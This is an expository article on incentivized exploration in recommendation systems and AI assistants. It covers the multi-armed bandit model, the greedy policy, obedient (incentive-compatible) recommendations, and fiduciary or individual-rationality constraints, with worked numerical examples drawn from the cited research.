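# Can an AI assistant learn from its users without leaving any of them worse off than acting alone?

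## How an assistant learns from the people it advises

Many systems that give advice also learn from the people who take it. A navigation app learns how fast a road is from the drivers who use it, and a restaurant site learns how good a restaurant is from diners' reports. AI assistants can learn this way too. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its suggested edits on records of which suggestions programmers accept, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

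What an assistant learns depends on what it recommends. If no driver has used a road recently, a navigation app has no fresh data on it and can get some only by sending someone there. That driver may arrive late, but later drivers get better directions. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report that the president of the navigation company Waze admitted that its app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. Together with work by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner, their paper opened a field now called incentivized exploration, which studies how a system can learn from people who look after their own interests and can ignore its advice. This also raises the moral question of what the system owes the driver it sends down the unknown road.

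### One user at a time

The basic model is short. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, sets it out as a loop that runs once for each user:

1. The system recommends something to the user who has just arrived.
2. The user chooses, and may choose something else.
3. The user receives a reward, which depends on the choice.
4. The system records the choice and the reward. Other users see neither.

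The user then leaves and the next one arrives. An *option* is something the system can recommend. Technical papers call it an action or an arm, after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino, and call the problem of choosing well among several unknown options a multi-armed bandit. The problem is older than the web and, according to Slivkins, came out of the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

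The difficulty lies in step 4, because the system sees only the result of the chosen option. When a driver takes the motorway, the system gets no evidence about the side road. If every round showed the rewards of all the options, the system could always recommend whatever looked best and still learn about the rest, and nobody would have to test an option for someone else's benefit. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) notes that with this full feedback, a learner can keep its total reward within a constant of what a fixed fallback would have given and still learn almost as well, but that the same guarantee hinders learning much more when the learner sees only the rewards of its own choices.

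Before anyone has tried an option, the system and its users have only a *prior*, the probabilities they assign to each option's possible values. A user without the system would choose the option that looks best on the prior, called the *default option*. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) uses the default option's value as the benchmark for what a user gets by acting alone.

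The model also makes the generous assumption that the system's only goal is to maximize its users' total reward. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor, which earns its money from advertising and so needs visitors, who come if the advice serves them. The assumption may not hold for every company, but it makes the problem more interesting, because the conflict between the system and the user still exists under it.

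### Options A and B

Suppose there are two options. Option A is worth 8 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 5. Option B is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 4. A is the default option. The two values are drawn independently before the first user arrives, then stay fixed and are the same for every user, so trying an option once reveals its value.

Real results are noisier than this, but Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, also assume fixed values, reasoning that the problems with incentives and information already appear in this simplest case. Their example has two options with means of 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are the means used here divided by ten.

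The first user chooses A based only on the prior. This reveals A's value to the system, which must then make a recommendation to the second user.

The assistant could follow the *greedy policy*, which always recommends the option that looks best on present knowledge. If A turned out to be worth 2, then B, with its mean of 4, looks better. The second user tries B, and the assistant recommends the better of the two to everyone afterwards. Nobody makes a sacrifice, because B was also the best bet for the second user. If A turned out to be worth 8, B looks worse by 4. Users who take A reveal nothing about B, so the policy recommends A to every user and never tries B.

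The alternative is *exploration*, recommending an option that currently looks worse to learn its value for the benefit of later users. Under full exploration, the assistant recommends B to the second user regardless of A's value, and everyone after that gets the better of the two. The values have only four possible combinations, so we can list what each of these later users receives.

| A is worth | B is worth | Chance | Acting alone | Greedy policy | Full exploration |
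|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The greedy policy and full exploration differ only in the first row, which covers the 20% of cases where B is worth 10 and A is worth 8. In those cases, every later user loses 2 under the greedy policy because nobody ever tried B. The average loss over all cases is 0.4 per user.

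The greedy policy does rather well. It raises the average from 5 to 6.6, out of a possible 7.0, and never recommends the option that looks worse. Its loss depends on how good the untried option might be. If B instead has a 4% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, its mean is still 4 and the greedy policy makes the same choices, but the loss per user rises from 0.4 to 1.84.

The usual measure of a learning system is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In the original example, the best option is worth 7.0 on average. Full exploration has an expected regret of 2 on the first user, 3 on the second, and none after that, so the total stays at 5 however many people arrive. The greedy policy starts better, with a regret of 3 over the first two users, but adds 0.4 for each later user, reaching about 402 after a thousand. If all thousand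 acted alone, total regret would be 2,000. Wu and colleagues count a learner as failing unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the greedy policy fails by their standard.

### How often the greedy policy gets stuck

Slivkins proves a general version of this failure. Scale the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1. With two options, the greedy policy never tries the second one with probability at least the difference between the two prior means:

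Pr[B never tried] ≥ (prior mean of A) − (prior mean of B)

In the example, this bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The true probability is 0.5, because the greedy policy never chooses B when A is worth 8. The bound is therefore loose, but it also holds for noisy rewards and for options whose values are related.

The proof tracks the expected lead of A over B given everything seen so far, which starts at 0.1 in the example. A new result can move the lead up or down, but the average over all possible results stays at 0.1, because any foreseeable change would already be part of the estimate. In the example, the lead goes to 0.4 if A is worth 8 and to −0.2 if A is worth 2, and the average of these is 0.1. The average is still 0.1 if we stop tracking the lead when the policy first chooses B, or when the users run out if it never does. When the policy chooses B, the lead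 is zero or negative, so the histories in which nobody ever tries B must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. The lead can never exceed 1, so those histories must have a combined probability of at least 0.1.

Ignoring B does no harm if B is bad. But Slivkins shows that when the two values are independent and the prior rules out no value between 0 and 1, the greedy policy's regret grows in proportion to the number of users. Algorithms that explore can keep regret to roughly the square root of that number.

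Publishing every past result instead of making recommendations does not help, because each user picks whatever looks best from those results, and together they follow the greedy policy. Kremer and colleagues give an example in which the first option is worth anything from −1 to 5 and the second anything from −5 to 5, with all values in each range equally likely. If users can see every result, someone tries the second option only when the first turns out to be worth less than zero, which happens one time in six.

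When rewards are noisy, the system can also get stuck after it has tried every option. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) recall the textbook case in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Each option gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the system starts with one result for each. If the better option happened to give 0 and the other gave 1, the greedy policy never goes back to the better one.

The same paper works out when such a trap exists. It defines a *decoy* as a false picture of the world that gives an inferior option its true value but makes that option the best. If A is worth 8 and B is worth 10, the decoy is a world where A is worth 8 and B is worth 0, since a user who takes A gets 8 in both worlds. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy policy succeeds in the long run, whatever data it starts from, exactly when there is no decoy. Without a decoy, learning what an inferior option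 is worth is enough to show that it is inferior. For instance, if everyone knew that the values of A and B added up to 18, a user who got 8 from A would know that B was worth 10. Decoys are common in most of the standard problems, although the proven chance of getting stuck on one can be very small.

Variation among users can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani and Bayati (2017) show that a greedy policy can learn at the best possible rate if the characteristics of the people it serves vary enough at random. An option that looks poor for one person may look best for the next, who then tries it out of self-interest. Slivkins and colleagues find that this appears to require a second condition, a simple formula linking people's characteristics to their rewards. When they assume only that similar cases have similar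 rewards, the greedy policy fails on almost every instance.

Repeated use gives people a reason to explore, but it does not solve the problem when rewards are noisy. Consider first a user who knows that A is worth 8 and will choose seven times. Trying B once gives up 4 in expectation but brings an average gain of 0.8 on each of the six later choices, or 4.8 in all, so this user would explore without prompting. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied the noisy case. In their model, each user sees all earlier results and makes a short run of choices, planned as well as possible, and each choice takes a little effort. One example is people who prompt an AI several times for the same task and then share what worked. For any fixed length of run, regret still grows in proportion to the number of users. A few unlucky results can make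 a good option look so poor that nobody with a short run ahead finds it worth another try, so someone has to supply exploration from outside.

### Who gives up what

In the earlier case where A is worth 8, the system is considering whether to recommend B to the second user. That user would get 8 from A and can expect 4 from B, so trying B loses them 4 on average. There is a 0.4 chance that trying B reveals it is worth 10, in which case each later user gains 2. Otherwise, later users go back to A and lose nothing. Each later user therefore gains 0.8 on average.

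Five later users are enough to balance the loss from trying B. With a thousand, the expected gain is 800 against a loss of 4, so a system that maximizes total reward will recommend B. The user who tries it receives none of the 800. In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) explain that exploring is worthwhile for the system, which is meant to do well over the long run, but not for the person it advises, who is there for one round. If users expect this and ignore the advice, the system loses its only source of data. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, note that each user would like the earlier ones to have explored.

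The explorer in this case also does worse in expectation than with no assistant, because a user acting alone would have taken A and received 8. The user expects only 5 from A, based on the prior, because only the system has observed the 8.

Regret adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, so it can't help decide whether this is acceptable. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, raise the point about clinical trials, where everybody learns from the patients who receive the worse treatment but only those patients suffer the loss. They describe two groups that share one option. Each group also has a better option of its own, though the first group's is not as good as the second's. The first group therefore loses less by testing the shared option, so the policy with the lowest total regret makes that group do all the testing, and the second group learns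 from the results without any loss.

Views differ on when a system may have users explore for the benefit of others. One view, which grew out of the work of Kremer and colleagues and of Mansour and colleagues, is that the system may ask any user to explore if following the recommendation is the user's best choice given what the user knows. Bahar and colleagues require each recommendation to have an expected reward at least as high as the default option's, given everything the system has seen. Wu and colleagues protect only the running total of rewards, which may not fall more than a set fraction below what the default would have earned, so individual users can still do worse. The remaining view is that nobody should explore for others without knowing it, so the system should either ask for consent, or pay users to explore as *Incentivizing exploration* (2014) proposes, or run no deliberate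 experiments and rely on the greedy policy.

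## The view that advice is fair if following it is the user's best choice

A driver who distrusts a navigation app's recommended route can take the usual one, so a system meant to get drivers to explore has to make its recommendations worth following. The first systems for incentivized exploration were designed around this requirement.

Kremer and colleagues had a practical reason for the requirement, since Waze would lose users if it too often sent them on worse routes to benefit others. Mansour and colleagues add a moral reason. Users can always ignore the recommendation and take the default option, so if following it is their best choice, they can expect to do at least as well as they would with the default. Exploration then lowers nobody's expected reward and improves the advice later users get.

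Supporters of this view also think such advice compares well with other ways of getting people to explore. Payment for joining a medical trial appeals more to poorer patients, and money does not fully make up for a bad outcome. Discounts attract people who care about prices, and a call for volunteers attracts people who like trying new things. These methods provide data only on the people who come forward, while recommendations that every user has reason to follow provide data on all users.

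### The obedience constraint

A user's best choice depends on what the user knows. In the standard model described by Slivkins (2017) in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, users know the prior, the rule by which the system chooses its recommendations, their own place in line and the recommendation they receive. Only the system knows how earlier users fared. This *information asymmetry* makes a recommendation valuable, because the recommendation conveys information the user cannot get any other way.

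The *obedience constraint* requires that, for every option X that the system might recommend and every alternative Y,

E[value of X − value of Y | the system recommends X] ≥ 0

where the expectation also assumes that all earlier users followed their recommendations. Technical papers call this Bayesian incentive compatibility, or BIC. The condition after the bar matters because a recommendation is itself evidence. A user who hears "B" should ask in which situations the system recommends B, and revise the estimate of A to match.

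With two options, the constraint amounts to a promise that users do at least as well as they would alone. A user who follows gets A except when the system recommends B, so the expected gain over always taking A is

Pr[the system recommends B] × E[value of B − value of A | the system recommends B]

and this is zero or more exactly when the user is right to accept B. With more options the constraint asks for more than that, as Mansour and colleagues point out. Suppose there is a third option, C, which is always worth 3, and the system recommends A if A is worth 8 and C if A is worth 2. Users who follow get 5.5 on average, which beats the 5 they would get alone. But a user who hears "C" can work out that A is worth 2, and should switch to B, with its mean of 4. The obedience constraint forbids this policy.

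The promise also depends on users not affecting one another's outcomes. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) studies rounds in which many users arrive together and affect one another, like drivers who cause congestion. In such rounds, a system designed to harm users could satisfy the obedience constraint and still leave them much worse off in total than in the worst equilibrium they might reach without it. This cannot happen when each round has only one user.

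### Why a recommendation is enough

A system could send its users reviews, averages or the whole history instead of just the name of an option, but this would not let it achieve anything that recommendations alone cannot.

Any scheme of messages can be replaced with one that sends only the name of the option each message would lead the user to choose. A user who hears "B" doesn't know which message it replaced, but B was the best choice under every message it could have replaced, so it is still the best choice on average over all of them. Users therefore choose as they did before, and the recommendations satisfy the obedience constraint, which requires that following them be the user's best choice. Economists call this the revelation principle. It assumes that users reason correctly about probabilities, that the system commits to its policy in advance, and that users trust it to keep to that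 policy.

Extra information can do harm, however, because publishing earlier results would bring back the greedy policy. The method works only if the system withholds them. Mansour and colleagues find a precedent in medical trials. Patients must receive some information before they consent, but the researchers know of no rule requiring a trial to reveal its results while it is still running. Guidance warns against leaks because patients and doctors might then favour whichever treatment was ahead.

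### What the second user will accept

In the example with two options, the first user has taken A, and the system knows whether A is worth 8 or 2. Suppose the system always recommends B to the second user when A is worth 2, and recommends B with probability q when A is worth 8. The second user knows this rule but not the value of A.

The chance of hearing "B" is 1/2 from the cases where A is worth 2, plus q/2 from the cases where A is worth 8. For a user who does hear "B", the expected value of A is therefore

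(1/2 × 2 + q/2 × 8) / (1/2 + q/2) = (2 + 8q) / (1 + q)

A user who hears "B" follows the advice if the expected value of A is then at most 4, the mean of B, which holds when q ≤ 1/2. At q = 1/2, this user thinks there is a one in three chance that A is worth 8, and expects 4 from either option. A user who hears "A" knows that A is worth 8 and has no reason to switch.

The system can thus get the second user to try B with a total probability of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 under the greedy policy. Slivkins proves a general formula for a default option with two possible values. The highest probability with which an obedient system can get the second user to try the other option is

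(high value of A − mean of A) / (high value of A − mean of B) = (8 − 5) / (8 − 4) = 3/4

which agrees. (Slivkins has users choose A when the two options look equally good, so there the system can come as close to 3/4 as it likes without reaching it.)

The next table shows what the second user expects when q = 1/2.

| A is worth | Recommendation | Chance | Acting alone | Following | Knowing A's value |
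|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | B | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | A | 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A user who follows the advice expects the same reward as from acting alone. If the system had simply told the user what A was worth, the user would have expected 6, which is 1 more. Exploration therefore takes away the whole benefit of the system's knowledge. The expected reward from following is 6 − 2q, so a system that explored less could leave the user with part of that benefit.

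All of the loss is in the second row, where the system recommends B even though it has the information that A is worth 8. This is the main objection to this view. The defence is that only the system can identify the second row in advance. The user has to decide whether to accept a recommendation of B without knowing which of the first two rows applies, and accepting leaves the user no worse off over the two rows combined.

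### Hidden exploration

That calculation was for one user and a very simple prior. Slivkins describes a general technique called *hidden exploration*, which also copes with noisy rewards. For each user, the system does one of two things:

1. With a small probability ε, it recommends whichever option it wants someone to test.
2. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best on its data.

The user cannot tell which of these happened. If ε is small enough, the system is much more likely to have recommended B because B looks good than to test it, so the user should follow the recommendation.

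How small is small enough? Let G be the amount by which B looks better than A on the system's data, so that G is negative when B looks worse. Let g be the average of G when we count its negative values as zero. This is what a user would gain, on average, from a system that always recommended the better-looking option instead of A. Slivkins proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, hidden exploration satisfies the obedience constraint whenever

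ε < g / 3

The proof first shows that only recommendations of B need checking. B is no better than A when averaged over all cases. So if B is better than A in the cases where the system recommends B, it must be worse in the cases where the system recommends A, and a user who is told to choose A should follow that advice too.

The next step is to add up B's advantage over A in all the cases where a user hears "B". The recommendations that follow the data contribute (1 − ε)g. The exploratory ones could do the most damage if they named B in every case where B looks worse and in no case where it looks better. Write d for the prior mean of A minus the prior mean of B. Overall, G must average −d. Its positive values contribute g to that average, so its negative values contribute −(g + d). Accepting B is therefore worthwhile, even in this worst case, if

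(1 − ε)g − ε(g + d) > 0, which means ε < g / (2g + d)

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, g and d are each at most 1. The denominator is then at most 3, which gives the simpler bound.

In the example, with rewards divided by ten, B looks better by 0.2 when A is worth 0.2, which happens half the time. So g is 0.1, and the general bound allows any rate below 1/30. The exact limit is 1/2, fifteen times as high. Most of the difference comes from the final simplification, because g / (2g + d) allows any rate below 1/3. The rest comes from the worst-case assumption. A system that explores by always recommending B also recommends it when A is worth 0.2, and in those cases the user would want B.

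Mansour and colleagues analyse a version that gives an exact answer for this example. After an initial group of users has taken A, the system divides the rest into phases of L people. In each phase it picks one person at random to try B and recommends the better-looking option to the others. Following the advice is each user's best choice if L is at least 1 + d/g, which is 2 in the example, or one explorer for every two users.

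### Making any learning algorithm obedient

The proof doesn't depend on how the system picks which options to test, so the system can leave that choice to any bandit algorithm, including one designed without incentives in mind. In the construction Slivkins describes, the system first recommends A to a fixed number of users. After that, with probability ε, it recommends whatever the algorithm would choose next and passes the resulting reward back to the algorithm. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best on the data from these exploratory rounds, and the algorithm skips those users.

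The obedience constraint only needs to be checked for the first user after the initial group. A rate that satisfies it for that user also satisfies it for every later user, because g never shrinks as data accumulate. The system could always ignore new data and recommend B in the same cases as before, for the same average gain, and using the new data can only improve on that.

The price is speed. If the algorithm controls only one recommendation in thirty, it needs about thirty times as many users to learn the same amount. The slowdown depends only on the prior, but for some priors it is enormous. (Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that tries each option as often as that option is likely to be the best, can do without the construction when the options' values are independent and it starts with enough data.)

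Mansour and colleagues extend the construction to systems that tailor advice to each user's characteristics, and to systems with aims of their own. A planner who wants lawmakers to ban the worst options could use obedient recommendations to study options that users would normally drop at once. A shop might prefer to sell its more expensive products. In all these cases, the obedience constraint gives a single user at least the value of acting alone, but it does not make the system share anything beyond that. Economists call a single round of this problem *Bayesian persuasion*, and they often study advisers whose interests are quite different from those of the person they advise. In one of Slivkins's examples, a prosecutor decides which evidence to look for in order to get a conviction.

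### Options that no user will try

Hidden exploration works only if B sometimes looks better than A, because the system hides its exploratory recommendations of B among those cases. Suppose that A is worth either 5.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. Its mean is still 5, but even its lower value now exceeds B's mean of 4. The second user knows this and will refuse B. The third user knows that the second refused and that the system has therefore learned nothing new about B, so the third refuses too, as does every later user. B has a 40% chance of being worth 10, but no obedient system can find out whether it is. On average, each user gets 2 less than the best option would give.

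The general condition is that, for some number n, there is a positive probability that B looks better than A, the default option, after n results from A. When the values of A and B are independent, this means that A must have some chance of being worth less than B's prior mean, which is how Kremer and colleagues state the condition.

Mansour and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary if users accept B only when they strictly prefer it. Suppose the condition fails and nobody has tried B. The system then knows only the results for A, and none of those could make B look better than A. The system computes its recommendation from those results, perhaps with some added randomness, so recommending B cannot make B look better than A either. The current user therefore refuses B, and each later user does the same for the same reason. The condition is also sufficient, because it makes g positive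 after enough results from A, and hidden exploration then works at some rate above zero.

Some priors fail the test less obviously, because they make the value of A independent of the difference between A and B. Under such a prior, the system can't learn which option is better from A's results, no matter how many it collects.

With more than two options, learning about one can make users willing to try another. For example, they may be willing to try C only after a disappointing result from B. In *Bayesian Exploration*, Mansour and colleagues call an option *explorable* if some obedient policy recommends it with positive probability, and they construct a policy that explores all such options step by step. No obedient policy can explore the remaining options, even if one of them is the best.

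### The best obedient policy for two options

Kremer and colleagues worked out which obedient policy gives users the highest total reward when there are two options, A and B, with fixed but unknown values. The first user takes A. The system then compares A's value with a rising series of thresholds. If the value is below the first threshold, the second user tries B. If it is between the first and second thresholds, the third user tries B, and so on. Once someone has tried B, every later user gets the better option.

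In the earlier example, A is worth anything from −1 to 5 and B anything from −5 to 5. If the system publishes A's value, the second user tries B only one time in six. If it doesn't reveal the value, it can recommend B whenever A is worth less than 1. In those cases A is worth 0 on average, the same as B, so the user is willing to follow the recommendation. The second user then tries B one time in three.

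The policy starts by exploring B when A has a low value, because a user gives up little by leaving a poor option. The same tolerance for loss therefore allows exploration in more cases. Learning about B early is also more useful when A is poor, since B is then more likely to turn out better.

Later users are easier to persuade than the second one, because by then a recommendation of B may mean that somebody has tried it and found it better. In the example with values of 8 and 2, B is still untried after the second user in only a quarter of cases, all of them with A worth 8. If the system explored in all of those cases, the third user would lose 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average. But compared with always taking A, the third user also gains an average of 1.8 from the cases where the second user has already tried B, because the system then recommends B only if it turned out to be worth 10. Following the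 recommendation is therefore the third user's best choice, and everyone from the fourth user on gets the better option for certain. Total regret is 5.2 however many people arrive, compared with 5 for unconstrained full exploration.

The strongest evidence for the view is that the obedience constraint barely reduces users' rewards in this example, where the greedy policy gets stuck half the time. Kremer and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as A has some chance of being worth less than B's mean, the number of users who have to explore stays below a limit that depends on the prior, not on how many people use the system. The loss from the exploration that remains after the second user is at most the difference between the two prior means, which is 1 in the example. Each later user brings at least a fixed expected gain to offset that loss, so the system soon finishes exploring.

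The best policy also stops exploring once too few users remain to benefit from the results. When A is worth 8, that means fewer than five users, as calculated earlier.

The results so far assume that users know their place in line. A user who thinks every place is equally likely has the same interests as the average user, who wants the system to explore as much as is useful. Kremer and colleagues show that the system can then explore that much and still meet the obedience constraint. Drivers are probably somewhere in between, since they know whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour but not how many others have gone ahead of them.

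### Recommending new products more than they deserve

Sometimes the default option is to do nothing. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) studies a new product, such as a film, that is either good or bad. From what users know at first, the film doesn't seem worth watching, so nobody would watch it unprompted. A recommendation system learns something from its own research and more from the people who watch. Che and Hörner allow the system to recommend the film to some users even when it has no good news about it, which they call "spamming".

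Suppose a film has a 40% chance of being good and costs half as much to watch as a good film is worth. The system's research identifies half of all good films before release, so it has good news 20% of the time, and it then recommends the film to everyone. The rest of the time, it recommends the film to half of its users. A user therefore receives a recommendation with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and receives one for a good film with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Recommended films are good half the time, which is just enough to cover the cost of watching. If the system recommended the film to more than half of its users when it had no good news, users would stop following its recommendations.

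In the full model, good news arrives gradually after release. At release, none has arrived, so users would know that an enthusiastic recommendation was unfounded, and the system cannot over-recommend. As time passes, users think it more likely that good news has come in, so the system can make more recommendations without it. Che and Hörner prove that the best policy is to make as many of these unfounded recommendations as users will follow until the system's own estimate of the film falls to a cutoff, and then to stop making them. If the initial estimate is above the cutoff, users as a whole learn more than they would from truthful recommendations, though more slowly than if the system could order people to watch.

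A system that does more research of its own can also over-recommend sooner, because its recommendations are more believable from the start. It has less room to over-recommend if users can wait, because early users may prefer to let others go first, and the system then has to make acting now at least as attractive as waiting. In a version with two periods, the best policy comes close to full honesty as users become more patient.

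Che and Hörner see signs of such policies in practice. Search engines such as Google periodically reshuffle their results to give exposure to little-known sites, and product ratings often look too generous. Sellers have their own reasons to inflate ratings, but judging by the model, even a platform that cared only about its users might leave some of the inflation in place.

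## The view that each recommendation must be judged by what the system knows

An obedient system may recommend B to the second user even when it knows that A is worth 8. Bahar and colleagues argue that users would naturally see this as a betrayal of trust, because the system expects its own advice to hurt them.

On this view, each recommendation must be judged by what the system knows when it makes it, separately for each user. Gains to later users cannot make up for a loss to this one. Neither can the gains this user would have had if A had been worth 2, because the system knows that A is worth 8. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of information asymmetry as manipulation, and adds that it is a poor fit for systems that could be held liable for their advice or that need users to keep coming back.

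### Fiduciary duty and two weaker promises

In law, a fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who must act in a client's interest. Bahar and colleagues take from this the requirement that a system use everything it knows in the interest of the user it is advising. They call a system that does so a *delegate*, because it chooses as the user would choose with the same knowledge. Let h stand for the history, meaning the prior and all the results the system has seen. A delegate's recommendation must satisfy, for every option X,

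E[value of the recommended option | h] ≥ E[value of X | h]

A strict fiduciary must match the best choice the user could make with the system's knowledge. Only the greedy policy does this, so a strict fiduciary rarely learns much. Bahar and colleagues accept that in some fields, such as banking and health care, nothing weaker may be acceptable. For other fields they propose *individual rationality* (IR), which only requires the system to match the default option.

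The promise comes in two versions. *Option-level IR*, which the paper calls ex-post IR, requires that every option X with a positive chance of being the recommendation satisfy

E[value of X | h] ≥ E[value of the default option | h]

*Lottery-level IR*, or ex-ante IR, applies when the system draws its recommendation at random. It requires only that the draw as a whole be good enough:

Σ Pr[the system draws X | h] × E[value of X | h] ≥ E[value of the default option | h]

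where the sum runs over all options. Since values are fixed and independent, the expected value of an option given h is its actual value if someone has tried it and its prior mean if nobody has. Both versions concern expectations, so a user who gets B when A is worth 2 can still end up with 0.

A delegate always satisfies option-level IR, and a system that satisfies option-level IR always satisfies lottery-level IR. To see how the first two differ, suppose that A is worth 2, B has turned out to be worth 10, and an untried option has a mean of 3. A delegate recommends B to everyone from then on. Option-level IR also lets the system recommend the untried option, because a user acting alone would have got only 2. That user expects 7 less than from B, but 1 more than from acting alone.

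### A lottery with a bad option in it

We add an option C, which is worth 12 with probability 1/12 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. We assume for now that users simply follow advice. Bahar and colleagues think this assumption fits cases where the system makes the choice itself, where users don't know what else is available, or where weighing the alternatives is too much work.

The first user must get A, because any lottery that includes B or C has a mean below 5. If A turns out to be worth 8, both versions of IR rule out B and C for the same reason, and the system recommends A to everyone. So IR does not help in the case where the greedy policy got stuck in the first example.

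If A is worth 2, the system may recommend B, with its mean of 4. Option-level IR rules out C. But a lottery that gives B a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 2/3 has a mean of

1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2

so lottery-level IR allows it. If the draw falls on B and B proves to be worth 10, the next user can face a lottery between B and C in which C has an even larger chance, q. The condition is now 10(1 − q) + q ≥ 2, which allows any q up to 8/9.

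The three standards therefore allow the following.

| What the system has seen | Delegate | Option-level IR | Lottery-level IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | A | A | A |
| A is worth 8 | A | A | A |
| A is worth 2 | B | A or B | C with a chance of up to 2/3, otherwise B |
| A is worth 2 and B is worth 10 | B | A or B | C with a chance of up to 8/9, otherwise B |
| A is worth 2 and B is worth 0 | A | A | A |

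How likely is it that someone eventually tries C when A is worth 2? The first lottery picks C with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3 it picks B, which is worth 10 in 40% of cases. The system can then repeat the second lottery until it lands on C. In the other 60% of cases B is worth 0, and no lottery that includes C can reach a mean of 2 any more. The total probability is

2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8

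Under the greedy policy it is 0, because C never looks better than A. It is also 0 under option-level IR.

### The user who draws C

A user who draws C seems to have the same complaint that Bahar and colleagues made on behalf of users of obedient systems, because the system recommended an option with a mean of 1 while knowing that A is worth 2. Their abstract describes a system that can never recommend an option it knows to be worse in expectation than acting alone. That description matches option-level IR, but their main algorithm satisfies only the lottery-level version.

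Their defence has to be that the promise applies before the draw. At that point the user has a 1/3 chance of getting B, which is 2 better than A in expectation, and a 2/3 chance of getting C, which is 1 worse, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. In the follow-up papers the system commits to the odds and a third party makes the draw, so the system doesn't choose who loses. An obedient system also relies on an average, but it averages over the cases where A is worth 8 and where A is worth 2, and it already knows which case it is in, whereas nobody knows the lottery's result in advance. This difference helps the defence, but only if the system keeps to the odds, and a user who sees only the recommendation C can't check this.

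The lottery also disadvantages users who do not draw C. At the odds above, everyone who enters it expects exactly 2, the same as from acting alone, although recommending B would have given them an expected 4. A human fiduciary who withheld that gain to learn something for other clients would breach the strict form of the duty. Bahar and colleagues present lottery-level IR as a compromise between that duty and systems with no guarantees for individual users, and they expect that authorities might require it in some domains.

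### Why the order of trials matters

Bahar and colleagues built an algorithm around lottery-level IR, Fiduciary Explore & Exploit (FEE). It has three phases:

1. **Primary exploration.** The first user gets A. The system then draws from lotteries over untried options, each with a mean at least equal to A's value. It stops when an option proves better than A, or when the untried options no longer allow such a lottery.
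2. **Secondary exploration.** If some option has proved better than A, the system mixes the best one found with each untried option in turn until users have tried them all. It skips any option that has no chance of beating the best one found.
3. **Exploitation.** Every later user gets the best option found.

The second phase is easy to run. Suppose A is worth a, the best option found is worth R, and the untried option has a mean of m. If m is at least a, the system can recommend the untried option outright. Otherwise it can draw the option with a chance of up to

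(R − a) / (R − m)

which gives (10 − 2) / (10 − 1) = 8/9 in the example. If all values are whole numbers from 0 to H, this chance is at least 1/H, so it takes at most H users on average to get an option tried. The order makes no difference to which options get tried in this phase, because a known good option can support any number of draws.

The system can't assume that in the first phase. When A is worth 2, B's mean is 2 above A's value and C's is 1 below it, so B can make up for C in a lottery. But this only works while B is untried or after it has proved good. If the system begins by recommending B on its own, there is a 60% chance that B is worth 0, which would leave nothing to offset C. Users would therefore try C only if B proved good, which has probability 0.4. Putting both options into the first lottery doubles the probability that C is tried to 0.8.

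FEE finds the best plan by working backwards from the points where primary exploration could end. If nothing has beaten A by then, the end point scores A's value. If something has, the score is the expected value of the best option among the one found and all those still untried, since secondary exploration will find it. The score of a plan is thus the average reward that users will get once exploration is over. For A worth 2, the two possible orders score

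C first: 1/12 × 12 + 11/12 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) ≈ 5.77

B first: 0.4 × (1/12 × 12 + 11/12 × 10) + 0.6 × 2 ≈ 5.27

The system is not allowed to recommend C first with certainty. The lottery recommends C first two times out of three and scores 5.60, so FEE chooses it.

With many untried options there are infinitely many possible lotteries, but FEE only needs to consider single options and lotteries over two. The proof splits any permitted lottery into these simpler ones. If the lottery includes an option whose mean is below A's value, it must also include one whose mean is above, or its overall mean would be too low. The proof pairs these two options in the proportion that makes their average exactly A's value, then removes as much of the pair as the lottery contains. The remainder still has a high enough mean, so this step can be repeated, and each step uses up at least one option. The result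 is a mixture of permitted pairs and permitted single options. The original lottery's score is the average of their scores, so the best of them scores at least as high as the original.

For example, a lottery with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of C has a mean of 2.2. It is the same as using a lottery with a 1/3 chance of B and a 2/3 chance of C 90% of the time, and recommending B the other 10%. Its score is 0.9 × 5.60 + 0.1 × 5.27 ≈ 5.57, slightly less than the 5.60 from using the 1/3 and 2/3 lottery every time.

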